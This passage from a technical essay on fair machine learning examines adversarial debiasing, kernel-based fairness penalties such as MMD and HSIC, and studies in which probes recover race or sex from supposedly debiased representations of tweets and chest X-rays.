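The gap enters as a square, so only about 0.0005 nats remain at a gap of 4 points, and 0.00003 at 1 point.

Zhang and colleagues' adversary received a continuous score, which carries at least as much information as the decision derived from it. If the scores of high-earning men and women followed normal curves of equal width, the score would carry about 0.003 nats of information about sex, which is somewhat more than the decision carries but not enough to change the conclusion.

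The false positive gap is smaller, at 6.7 points, yet it gives the adversary about 0.010 nats of information about sex among low earners, because false positives are rare and the men's rate was nearly four times the women's. Low earners also make up three quarters of the data. About 95% of the information the adversary could gain from the original decisions, given the outcomes, came from low earners. Training against this adversary therefore pushes the predictor much harder to equalise false positive rates than false negative rates.

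These numbers also fit the drift towards parity. An adversary that ignores the true outcome can gain 0.023 nats from the decision, about three times the 0.008 nats it can gain by using the outcome properly.

Anyone monitoring the training faces the same problem. Zhang and colleagues' proof implies that the adversary's loss should end at H(Z | Y), which is 0.612 on these data. The best adversary's loss against the original, unequal decisions is only slightly lower, at 0.604. A reading of 0.612 might therefore mean that the error rates are equal, or that the adversary hasn't yet learned anything from the prediction.

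### Small groups and noisy batches

Each gradient step uses a small batch of people. A random batch of 256 from the 2018 test set would contain about 51 high-earning men and 9 high-earning women. With so few women, the difference in false negative rates within a batch has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, more than twice the 8-point gap. In about a third of batches, men would have the higher false negative rate, which would push the predictor the wrong way. About one in eleven batches of 64 would contain no high-earning women.

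The errors from individual batches partly cancel over thousands of steps, which is why training works at all. But the adversary has to average over many batches to find the difference between groups in the predictor's outputs, and the predictor keeps changing in the meantime.

### Remedies within the game

To counter the drift towards parity, Zhang and colleagues increased the weight α on the adversary, setting α = √t at step t. By step 10,000 the adversarial term counts 100 times as much as at the start, which helps to offset the adversary's signal fading as the error rates approach each other. To prevent divergence, they also shrank the predictor's step size η in proportion to 1/t, so that αη still falls towards zero. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so the rising α probably affected the direction of the steps more than their length.

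Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* example uses a similar schedule to train for demographic parity on the Adult data. The script sets α to 0.3√t, gradually lowers the learning rate and checks the model every 50 steps. At the first three checks, the share of people assigned to one income class was 60%, 5% and 9%, while accuracy was 61%, 80% and 81%. The third check met the stopping rule with a parity gap of 0.0035, but the gap on the test data was 0.033. A nearly identical script elsewhere in Fairlearn's documentation, with the same random seed, ended with a test gap of 0.127. The two scripts may have been run with different software versions, but that would not change the results of a stable method so much.

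The script's stopping rule also rejects any model that puts more than 99% of people in one class. This guards against mode collapse, in which the predictor gives everyone the same answer, so no adversary can infer group membership from its outputs. Fairlearn's guide describes collapse as a real problem on this dataset.

Other advice concerns the lagging adversary. The documentation for AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, a tool in a library for language processing, recommends three changes:

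- Small initial weights for the adversary keep the predictor from adapting to an opponent that is confidently wrong.
- A higher learning rate for the adversary helps it to keep up when the predictor becomes good at hiding the group.
- Lower step sizes for both networks, relative to ordinary training, reduce the risk of divergence.

The last two pull against each other, and the documentation leaves the balance to the user.

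Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) used gradient reversal for the adversarial models in *FFB*, their benchmark of fairness methods, because they found it more stable. The reason isn't obvious, since gradient reversal updates both networks simultaneously, and simultaneous updates spiral outwards in the toy problem. It may be more stable because it leaves out the projection. Near equality the adversary's gradient is mostly noise, so projecting the predictor's gradient against it removes useful movement at random. Even with gradient reversal, raising the strength setting did not reliably make adversarial debiasing fairer, though it did for most of the other methods.

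Han and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a tenth every 50 training steps and stopped once it fell below 0.00001, which gave steady fairness measurements. Steady measurements don't necessarily mean that training has converged. If the step size in the toy problem is 1/t, the pair slows down along its orbit, and its distance from the solution never doubles but never shrinks either.

Several adversaries can find more information about group membership than one can. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) used up to 20 adversaries to remove a different kind of bias from models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Twenty adversaries removed more bias than one did, and larger representations needed more adversaries. But adversaries that start out similar may all learn the same clue, so *Diverse Adversaries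 for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) adds a penalty that encourages each adversary to learn features unrelated to the others'. This reduced bias further and made training more stable. Both papers study adversaries that take a representation as input. An output adversary receives a single number, so there is less for a second one to find.

Balanced sampling is the only remedy that strengthens the signal. With equal numbers of men and women among the high earners, the 8-point gap would provide about 0.0035 nats of information, nearly double the amount without balancing. A batch of 256 with 64 people from each combination of sex and income would halve the standard error to about 9 points, and only one batch in six would show the gap in the wrong direction. However, the same few high-earning women would appear repeatedly, so the networks may fit details specific to them.

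### Replacing the adversary with a formula

Orgad and Belinkov avoid the two-model game. They keep a second network that predicts the group from the representation, but never use its gradient to change the representation. Instead, they multiply each person's contribution to the main loss by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the probability the second network assigns to the person's true group. The main model therefore learns mostly from people whose group is hard to predict. With γ = 2, a person's loss is multiplied by 0.01 when s = 0.9 and by 0.25 when s = 0.5.

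Most other methods drop the second network and add a penalty to the loss:

L_P + λ × (measured difference between the groups' scores).

Training now minimises a single loss, with no adversary that has to keep up with the predictor. It can still stop at a local minimum, but there are no longer two competing models to make it cycle. For equalised odds, the penalty compares the groups within each outcome class and adds the results, as *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) sets out for one of the measures below.

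The simplest version, a gap penalty, compares the groups' average predicted probabilities. Its weakness, described earlier, is that equal averages can hide unequal decisions.

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google production system that flags items for breaking a product policy. Google needed a method that was simple to maintain and did not require a different cut-off for each demographic group, because it did not know most users' groups. The team first tried an adversary and found it effective but sometimes unstable and difficult to train reliably. They replaced it with a penalty on the absolute correlation between the score and group membership, calculated only on items that complied with the policy because the aim was equal false positive rates.

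For one of the two groups studied, the false positive rate was originally 1.44 times that of everyone else. Training with an adversary reduced the ratio to 1.04, and using a correlation penalty instead reduced it to 1.05. The penalty was no fairer by this measure. Its advantage was more stable training, though the paper gives no figures for stability. The paper also acknowledges that a low penalty does not provably mean equal error rates.

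With two groups, the reason is easy to see. If p is one group's share of the items and σ the standard deviation of all the scores, then

|correlation| = √(p(1 − p)) × |difference in average scores| / σ.

The correlation penalty is a gap penalty divided by the spread of the scores. Dividing by the spread prevents a predictor from lowering the penalty just by moving every score closer to the middle. But the correlation is still zero whenever the groups' average scores match.

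### Comparing whole distributions

A kernel is a formula for how similar two scores are. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, Google's follow-up, used

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / l²),

which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length l. Their penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

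average k within group A + average k within group B − 2 × average k between the groups.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the largest difference between the two groups in the average of any smooth function of the score. In effect, it is an adversary whose best strategy is given by a formula. The MMD is zero if the groups have the same distribution of scores, because people's scores are then as similar across groups as within them.

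The earlier example shows how these penalties differ. Everyone in group A who would repay has a score of 0.6, while in group B half of those who would repay have 0.9 and half have 0.3. The kernel penalties below use l = 0.1 and groups of equal size. Their values are on different scales, so the relevant comparison is whether each is zero.

| Penalty | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0 |
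| Correlation | 0 |
| MMD | 1.50 |
| Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) | 0.19 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 17.3 |

The length l has to suit the data. Setting l = 10 makes all scores between 0 and 1 nearly indistinguishable, so the MMD in the example drops to about 0.000002 and the penalty again compares little more than averages. Prost and colleagues got good results with l between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores. In a production classifier, replacing correlation with the MMD lowered the ratio of false positive rates between the protected group and the majority from 5.22 to 2.82, without harming the main task.

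HSIC measures whether pairs of people with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. It had the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness in Han and colleagues' benchmark, and it extends easily to attributes such as age. When there are two groups, and group similarity is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals the MMD multiplied by 2p²(1 − p)², where p is one group's share of the data. That factor is 0.125 for groups of equal size and 0.0045 when one group is 5% of the data, so at a fixed λ the penalty almost disappears for a small minority.

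The newest of these penalties comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. It uses the same three averages as the MMD but takes their logarithms:

log(average k within A) + log(average k within B) − 2 log(average k between A and B).

The logarithm in the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty helps when the groups' scores are far apart. Suppose training moves the higher scores in group B from 0.9 to 0.8, closer to group A's 0.6. The MMD hardly changes, from 1.50 to 1.48, because the kernel's value is close to zero at both distances. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty falls from 17.3 to 8.7, so its gradient gives a much clearer direction.

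Liu and colleagues emphasise a different advantage, proving that for normal distributions their measure never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They describe their measure as a tighter bound, but the inequality does not support much, because it guarantees that the new measure is small when the older one is, and a fairness guarantee would need the reverse. The better argument is their experimental finding that the balance between accuracy and fairness was more stable across settings.

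*Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) offers firmer theory for another penalty, which sorts each group's scores and compares them rank by rank. In the example, the sorted scores differ by 0.3 at every rank. The paper proves that as the sample grows, the directions in which this penalty pushes the weights approach those for the whole population, but it doesn't prove that training finds the fairest or most accurate predictor. No comparable result covers an adversary that is still learning.

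### What a penalty does not fix

Direct penalties still depend on group differences measured in small batches. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) penalises the squared difference between two groups' average scores, and its algorithm omits the penalty when a batch contains only one group. *MIFair* (2026), which penalises mutual information directly, requires batches large enough to represent every subgroup. Equalised odds is harder still, because each batch must include members of every group with each outcome.

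Equality within every batch does not guarantee equality overall. Suppose one batch has nine people from group A and one from group B, and the predictor approves all ten. The next has one from A and nine from B, and the predictor rejects all ten. Approval rates are equal within each batch, but overall the predictor has approved 90% of group A and 10% of group B. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) works out when equality within batches does guarantee equality overall, and uses a fixed mix of groups in each batch when batches are large enough. For smaller batches, it adjusts the penalty as it goes, so that single batches may break the fairness limit while the total stays within it.

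*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) links group imbalance to worse fairness on new data. On the Adult dataset, balanced batches reduced the demographic parity gap on test data by 65–80% for models trained with HSIC. Some of that improvement may come from the factor 2p²(1 − p)², because balancing the groups also strengthens the penalty.

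## Whether the group is really hidden

When an adversary performs at chance during training, the representation may contain no information about the group, or the adversary may have failed to detect it. To tell which, researchers freeze the trained model and train a new classifier, called a probe or an attacker, to predict the group from the representation. If the probe beats chance on people it was not trained on, the representation still reveals the group, whatever the training adversary's accuracy was.

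### The experiment on tweets

Madras and colleagues included a check of this kind in their 2018 experiments on health records. Later that year, Elazar and Goldberg made it the focus of a study, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on two tasks, predicting whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. They first deleted the emojis and mentions from the tweets.

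The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age, each coded as two groups. The race labels came from an older collection that estimated race from an author's location and wording, so they are close to labels of dialect. Annotators took the gender and age labels, which covered 436 authors, from names, photographs and LinkedIn profiles. Every dataset contained equal numbers of tweets for each combination of task answer and group, so guessing succeeds half the time.

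Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder that turned each tweet into 300 numbers, which were the input to a predictor and a gradient-reversed adversary, each with one hidden layer. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. When the predictor's task was sentiment and the protected attribute was race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, and the attacker's was 56.0%.

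| Task | Protected attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The training adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in all four cases. Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance in predicting an author's race on the sentiment task, but only about a sixth for gender. With 10,000 test tweets, random variation typically shifts accuracy by half a point, which is far too little to explain the attacker's 56% accuracy.

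Because the data were balanced, none of this leak can come from a correlation between group and task label, which could explain some of the leak in the health records.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. On sentiment and race, increasing its hidden units from 300 to as many as 8,000 did not help. Raising its weight to five times the default left the sentiment predictor useless, at 50% accuracy. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. Larger adversaries did help with gender and age, though no setting worked best everywhere and none removed the leak completely.

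### Why a fresh probe succeeds

Overfitting does not explain why attackers can still recover the group. If it did, the encoder would hide the group in its training tweets and fail only on new ones. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers were still right 58% to 64% of the time, so the encoder had not fully hidden the group even in the tweets it was trained on. A difference in size does not explain the result either, because the attacker and the adversary had the same architecture.

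The most likely reason is that the adversary lags behind an encoder that keeps changing. The two-weight game in the previous section starts this way. Its scores lean strongly towards group A (x = 1), but the adversary gives them no weight (y = 0) and so performs at chance. A new classifier trained on those scores would detect the lean within a few steps, and the encoder, now frozen, couldn't change them in response.

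Training also corrects the encoder only for the group information the adversary currently uses. Suppose two numbers in the representation each reveal the group, and the adversary relies on the first. The encoder then learns to scramble the first number, but the adversary's loss provides no gradient for changing the second. Once the adversary switches to the second, group information can return to the first. So whenever training stops, one of the two numbers may still reveal the group.

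Rare words seem to add to the problem. When Elazar and Goldberg trained ten attackers, the tweets that nearly all of them classified correctly by race contained rarer words than the tweets that split them evenly. The encoder has few chances to learn to disguise a word that appears in few batches. But rare words are only part of the explanation, because swapping components between a leaky encoder and a better one showed that most of the leak came from the part that combines words into a sentence, and less from the numbers stored for individual words.

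### Probes that do not transfer

A probe can also succeed by learning peculiarities of one sample. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments. After adversarial training, the attackers were 53% to 54% accurate on people whose tweets had not appeared in training. On tweets from other sources, blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, most results were close to 50%, although age in blogs reached 55%.

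Probes of the ordinary model transferred just as badly. One predicted age with 68% accuracy for new authors from the same collection, but only about 50% to 51% on other data. With 436 authors and up to 1,000 tweets from each, an attacker may learn what a few people like to write about. Barrett and colleagues also showed 28 volunteers the tweets for which the attackers had been most confident of the author's gender, and the volunteers could not reliably tell men from women.

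These results considerably weaken the 2018 evidence on gender and age, but not the evidence on race. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and the original attacker for race had done better on a new set of 166,000 tweets (59.7%) than on the first test set. Poor transfer could mean that the representation of a hotel review contains no information about the group, or that it contains this information in a form that an attacker trained on tweets has not learned to detect. Training a new probe on the reviews would distinguish between these explanations.

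### Mouse tissue and chest X-rays

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found a leak with the same check in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while an adversary tried to recover other attributes of each sample. The training looked successful, because the adversary's loss rose and levelled off, and its guesses became less correlated with the truth. But a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered a considerable amount of information about those attributes. It mostly recovered less as the adversary's weight increased, though not at every step. Logistic regression is one of the simplest probes, so this result is a lower limit on the leak.

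Paul and colleagues suggest two causes, a weak adversary and attributes correlated with the target. The second may well apply to their data, but it can't explain the leak in the balanced tweets.

The most thorough recent test used chest X-rays, and its results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. If a probe for "male" scores two men at 0.9 and 0.6 and two women at 0.7 and 0.2, the man scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not rise when a probe always predicts the larger group.

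In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They used a standard adversary, which tries to recover the patient's sex from the representation, and a class-conditional one, which takes the diagnosis into account. They ran each adversary at eight strengths with five random seeds.

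| Condition | Adversary | Probe AUROC for sex, all patients | Among patients without the condition | Among patients with it | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | Standard | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.033 |
| Edema | Class-conditional | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.074 |
| Cardiomegaly | Standard | 0.947 | 0.951 | 0.928 | 0.037 |
| Cardiomegaly | Class-conditional | 0.944 | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.078 |

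In a companion experiment, a probe of an ordinary edema model had an AUROC of 0.961, so the adversaries had hidden almost nothing. If a probe's scores for the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to about 88% accuracy on groups of equal size. On the same assumption, the 56% accuracy for race in the tweets corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.58.

The representation reveals more about a patient's sex than the diagnosis alone would. The probe predicted sex nearly as well among patients with the same diagnosis as it did overall. If the representation revealed sex only because the disease is more common in men, the probe would have failed within each diagnosis.

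Yet the equalised odds gaps are small. Parikh and colleagues do not give the formula for their gap, so these figures can't be compared directly with gaps from other studies. Diagnostic AUROC stayed at about 0.84, the same as for the ordinary model, so the gaps aren't small because the model became worse at diagnosis, which they warn can happen. Oddly, the class-conditional adversary, the one designed for equalised odds, left the larger gap, though for edema the gap had a standard deviation of 0.025 across runs. Neither adversary had hidden the patient's sex, so there is no theoretical reason to expect either one to do better.

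### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so it cannot detect some patterns. Suppose the representation has two numbers, each either +1 or −1. They always have the same sign in group A and opposite signs in group B, and the two possible pairs within each group are equally common. Any weighted sum is then as likely to be higher for a member of A as for a member of B, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that multiplies the two numbers gets +1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, so it always identifies the group correctly.

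This happens with real images too. Parikh and colleagues compared 51 configurations of methods for hiding sex in the edema task. One method first expands the representation with random nonlinear features and then removes everything that a linear probe could use. Linear probes of the resulting representation performed near chance, but the best probe had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91.

| Method | Configurations | Diagnostic AUROC | Probe AUROC for sex |
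|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Several adversaries at once | 3 | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
| MMD penalty | 5 | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| HSIC penalty | 5 | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
| Random features with linear removal | 3 | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| Obliviator (nonlinear removal after training) | 3 | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Same output for everyone | 1 | 0.500 | 0.502 |

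Adversarial training can come close to hiding a patient's sex, as the version with several adversaries did at its strongest setting, though its diagnoses got somewhat worse. Results vary widely, even between settings of a single method, and each configuration ran with only one random seed, so small differences between rows mean little. A probe that does no better than chance is also weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because a different kind of probe might still find the group.

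### Leakage and error rates

If the representation has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome, any predictor that uses only the representation satisfies equalised odds. But a predictor can also satisfy equalised odds when the representation reveals the group. For example, a lender's representation might consist of a repayment estimate that satisfies equalised odds and the borrower's group label. If the predictor uses only the estimate, its error rates are equal across groups, but a probe can still recover the group from the representation every time.

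Real predictors also discard much of the information in their representations. Parikh and colleagues probed an ordinary edema model on data from which they had removed half of the positive images of women. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe of the representation predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.978, while a probe given only the model's final risk score reached 0.613. The last layer had discarded most of the information about sex without being trained to.

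Madras and colleagues proved that the best adversary's score is a ceiling on a classifier's gap, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to the gap of any particular classifier. For the edema model trained with the standard adversary, the probe results imply a score of about 1.5 out of 2, again assuming normal curves, which is far above the actual predictor's gap.

A probe's failure to detect the group can also mislead, if the probe tests for the wrong kind of independence. Hiding the group does not guarantee equalised odds even when the data are balanced as Elazar and Goldberg's were, though they argue in an appendix that it does. Suppose that half the borrowers in each of two equally large groups repay, and that the representation is a single bit, equal to 1 for repayers in group A and defaulters in group B, and 0 for everyone else. The bit is 1 for half of each group, so no probe can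 use it to do better than guess. A predictor that approves everyone whose bit is 1 approves all the repayers in group A and none of the repayers in group B. As with Beutel and colleagues' balanced samples, only the average of the true and false positive rates has to match across the groups.

A probe meant to test for equalised odds therefore has to run separately within each outcome class. In this example it would identify the group every time. If the only concern is one predictor's error rates, a probe is unnecessary, because anyone with outcomes and group labels for new people can measure the rates directly.

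### Reuse and privacy

Leakage matters more when other people will use the representation. The probe of the edema model is a classifier built on the model's representation, and its "positive" rates for men and women differ greatly among patients with the same diagnosis. A buyer who wanted to discriminate could use that classifier unchanged.

A firm that buys an encoder may end up using race without intending to. Elazar and Goldberg tested DeepMoji, a published encoder trained to predict emojis from 1.2 billion tweets and advertised as a general tool for detecting sentiment and sarcasm. An attacker network predicted the race of a tweet's author from the encoder's output with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than the 83.9% achieved by a network they had trained for that purpose on the raw text. A firm that builds a hiring tool on such an encoder gives its model easy access to race, and if past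 hiring favoured one racial group, using race will help the model fit the training data.

Another of their experiments shows how readily a network responds to that reward. They changed the sentiment data so that 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from one racial group and 80% of those in the other class came from the other group. The attacker's accuracy on the ordinary encoder rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, even though they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data.

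When the goal is privacy, revealing group membership is itself a harm. If a shared representation reveals an attribute that a patient has not disclosed, the patient is exposed even if every diagnosis based on that representation is fair. Privacy also requires more than equalised odds, which allows a representation to reveal the group to the extent that the true outcome does.

Random noise offers less protection than a test on a single representation suggests. In three configurations that Parikh and colleagues tried, the encoder produced a slightly different, noisy representation each time it processed an X-ray. A probe could learn almost nothing about the patient's sex from one representation, but the protection failed when the probe had several from the same X-ray, since averaging them removes much of the noise.

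### Guarantees in place of an adversary's verdict

Some methods restrict the encoder so that an auditor doesn't have to search for the best adversary. If the representation can take only a limited number of values, the auditor can count how many members of each group have each value. The best adversary guesses whichever group is over-represented at that value, so its score can be calculated from the counts, with a margin for sampling error. FARE, one of the methods Luo and colleagues tested, issues certificates for representations of this type. The certified limits held in their experiments but were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted. Luo and colleagues suspect that the small number of possible values restricts what the representation can express.

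Fair normalizing flows, which Parikh and colleagues used for their main experiments, take a different route. The encoder is a reversible transformation, so the probability of each representation in each group can be computed from the probability of the original input. The best adversary's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is then

(1 + TV) / 2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set of representations. On Dutch census data the formula gave a limit of 51%. The limit relies on estimates of how the original inputs are distributed, which are much harder to make for X-rays than for a few census categories.

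Luo and colleagues' method tests the encoder with a separate adversary, trained after the encoder is finished. The user sets a limit for the gap and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The program calculates a confidence interval for the gap that this adversary achieves on a reserved part of the data, and releases the encoder only if the whole interval is below the limit. It doesn't test a second encoder on the same reserved data, because after enough attempts one would pass by luck.

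The experiments concern demographic parity, but an appendix extends the method to equalised odds. The program runs the test once on people with a positive outcome and once on people with a negative outcome, and allows each test half of the acceptable probability of error. The guarantee therefore covers only tasks whose true outcomes are known when the encoder is tested.

The test also needs a lot of data. In their experiment on the Adult income data, the reserved part would contain about 2,500 people, only about 90 of them high-earning women. If the adversary labelled half of the high earners as men, the interval for the difference between the sexes would extend about 11 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Even an encoder that hid sex perfectly would usually fail the test if the ceiling were 5 points.

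The proof assumes the best possible adversary, which Luo and colleagues say they approximate with a trained one. This adversary's task is easier than that of the one used in training, because the encoder is no longer changing. But the confidence level accounts only for chance variation in who is in the reserved data. So if the adversary misses a pattern such as the product of two signs, the interval can be narrow and close to zero while the representation still reveals the group.

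## When groups have different base rates

An encoder that passes every probe may have achieved marginal invariance, meaning that its representation has the same distribution in both groups. Any predictor built on such a representation satisfies demographic parity. As shown earlier, it must then violate equalised odds if the base rates differ and it predicts better than chance. Hiding the group completely is therefore the wrong goal if we want equal error rates, and it also forces the predictor to make mistakes.

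### A floor under the errors

Let p_A and p_B be the base rates, and let q be the share of positive predictions, which parity makes the same in both groups. Write e_A and e_B for the share of each group that the predictor gets wrong. A correct prediction counts equally towards the predicted positives and the actual positives, so only mistakes can make the two shares differ. Hence e_A is at least |p_A − q|, e_B is at least |q − p_B|, and

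e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

Parikh and colleagues credit this bound to *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019), among others. Zhao and Gordon prove it in much the same way as above in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). They also give a version for predictors that satisfy parity only roughly, where the lower bound is the difference in base rates minus the parity gap.

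For the 200 borrowers, with repayment rates of 50% and 20%, the floor is 0.30. Approving 50 people from each group puts all 30 unavoidable mistakes in group B, while approving 35 from each puts 15 in each group. Any other value of q between the base rates divides the same 30 mistakes differently.

In the Adult test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 590 of the 5,421 women (10.9%) and 3,256 of the 10,860 men (30.0%) are high earners. Under parity, the error rates for women and men must therefore sum to at least 0.19. A predictor achieves parity with the fewest mistakes by labelling 30% of the women as high earners, which means 1,035 wrong labels for women and none for men. Overall accuracy could still be 93.6%, because women are only a third of the data.

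That is well above the 86.0% that the ordinary predictor achieved. Its error rates, 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men, already sum to 0.245. So the theorem rules out a perfect predictor, but it does not prove that parity would have cost this imperfect one any accuracy. The evidence for a cost comes from training. Zhao and Gordon attached a representation adversary to a network with three hidden layers and increased the adversary's weight, again on the Adult data:

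| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

At a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the parity gap and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and hardly changed the gap. The published figures imply that 12.4% of the predictions for women were then wrong, compared with 11.3% if every woman had been labelled a low earner. Zhao and Gordon present the rising error as confirmation of their theory, but the floor their theory sets at that weight is only about 0.17. Most of the increase must have come from the training, which presumably discarded information that parity allows a predictor to keep.

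### Why equalised odds has no such floor

Equalised odds allows the perfect predictor, as noted earlier, so no difference between the groups' base rates can force a mistake.

The representation-level counterpart of equalised odds is class-conditional invariance, which means that among people with the same true outcome, the representation has the same distribution in every group. In lending, repayers must have the same distribution in group A as in group B, and so must defaulters, but the proportions of repayers and defaulters may differ between groups. This permits a perfect predictor, whose parity gap equals the difference in base rates, so the approximate version of the error floor falls to zero.

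The absence of a floor doesn't make a predictor accurate, and equalised odds does not make it equally accurate in both groups. If the groups share a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), then

|e_A − e_B| = |p_A − p_B| × |FPR − FNR|.

The lender's corrected predictor has an FPR and an FNR of 20%, so it is correct for 80% of each group. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained predictor missed about 44% of high earners and mislabelled about 7% of low earners, a gap of 0.37 between the two error rates. The groups' base rates differ by 0.19, so the formula gives a difference in accuracy of 0.19 × 0.37, or about 7 points, which matches the published counts.

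### Two adversaries and balanced errors

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, designed a method to make both the error rates and the overall accuracies equal. This is CFair, the successor to Madras and colleagues' method mentioned earlier. It replaces the usual error with a balanced error, the FPR plus the FNR, so that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. The training looks for

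min over encoder and predictor, max over adversaries, of B(Y) − λ[B₀(Z) + B₁(Z)].

Here B(Y) is the predictor's balanced error. B₀(Z) is the balanced error of an adversary that guesses the group among people with Y = 0, and B₁(Z) is the balanced error of a second adversary that does the same among people with Y = 1. The sum in square brackets is 2 minus the score that Madras and colleagues used, so the fairness target is the same as theirs. Unlike theirs, this method gives each outcome class its own adversary and also balances the predictor's errors.

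Madras and colleagues' guarantee of equalised odds still holds, provided that no adversary can do better than chance. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under equalised odds, the parity gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates, and the two groups' error rates sum to at most twice the balanced error. The second bound holds because each group's error rate is a weighted average of the FPR and the FNR, so it cannot exceed their sum. Because of this bound, the method minimises the balanced error instead of the ordinary one.

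In practice the program minimises log-loss and weights each person by the inverse of their class's frequency. In the Adult dataset, about a quarter of people are high earners, so a mistake about a high earner counts roughly three times as much as one about a low earner. This makes the predictor label more people as high earners, and accuracy falls because most of the additional people are low earners.

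The experiments matched this expectation. On Adult, Zhao and colleagues' full method, a variant that didn't balance the predictor's errors, and Madras and colleagues' 2018 method all reached small equalised odds gaps. The variant, which used two adversaries, did better than the 2018 method, which also left the predictor's loss unbalanced. Only the full method also brought the accuracy gap from about 12 points to nearly zero, at the highest of five settings for λ and with a clear loss of accuracy. An accuracy gap of zero is weak evidence of quality on its own, since a predictor that tosses a coin for each person also has one.

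On COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend within two years, the method lost less accuracy than its competitors as λ increased. Outcomes are nearly balanced, with 47% of defendants reoffending, and the two racial groups are nearly equal in size. Zhao and colleagues think their method suits this kind of data. They report these results mostly as curves, without repeated runs to show how noisy they are.

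### A direct comparison of the two targets

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues published the most direct comparison of marginal and class-conditional invariance, using five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To vary the base rates, they trained and tested on four versions of the tabular data: the original, one with the groups' base rates made equal, and two with 50% or 75% of the positive cases deleted from the group with the lower rate. For the X-rays, they deleted half of the positive images of women. They trained every configuration from three random seeds, for a total of 1,800 runs on the tabular data alone.

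Their encoders were fair normalising flows, the reversible transformations described earlier, because adversarial training had failed to hide patients' sex in the X-rays. The experiment is therefore evidence about what an encoder should hide and only indirectly about whether adversarial training can hide it.

The table shows the equalised odds gaps after the 50% deletion, at the strongest settings.

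| Task | Approximate base rates | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | 6%, 31% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census: high-level occupation | 20%, 62% | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime: high violent crime | 15%, 69% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit: default next month | 12%, 25% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
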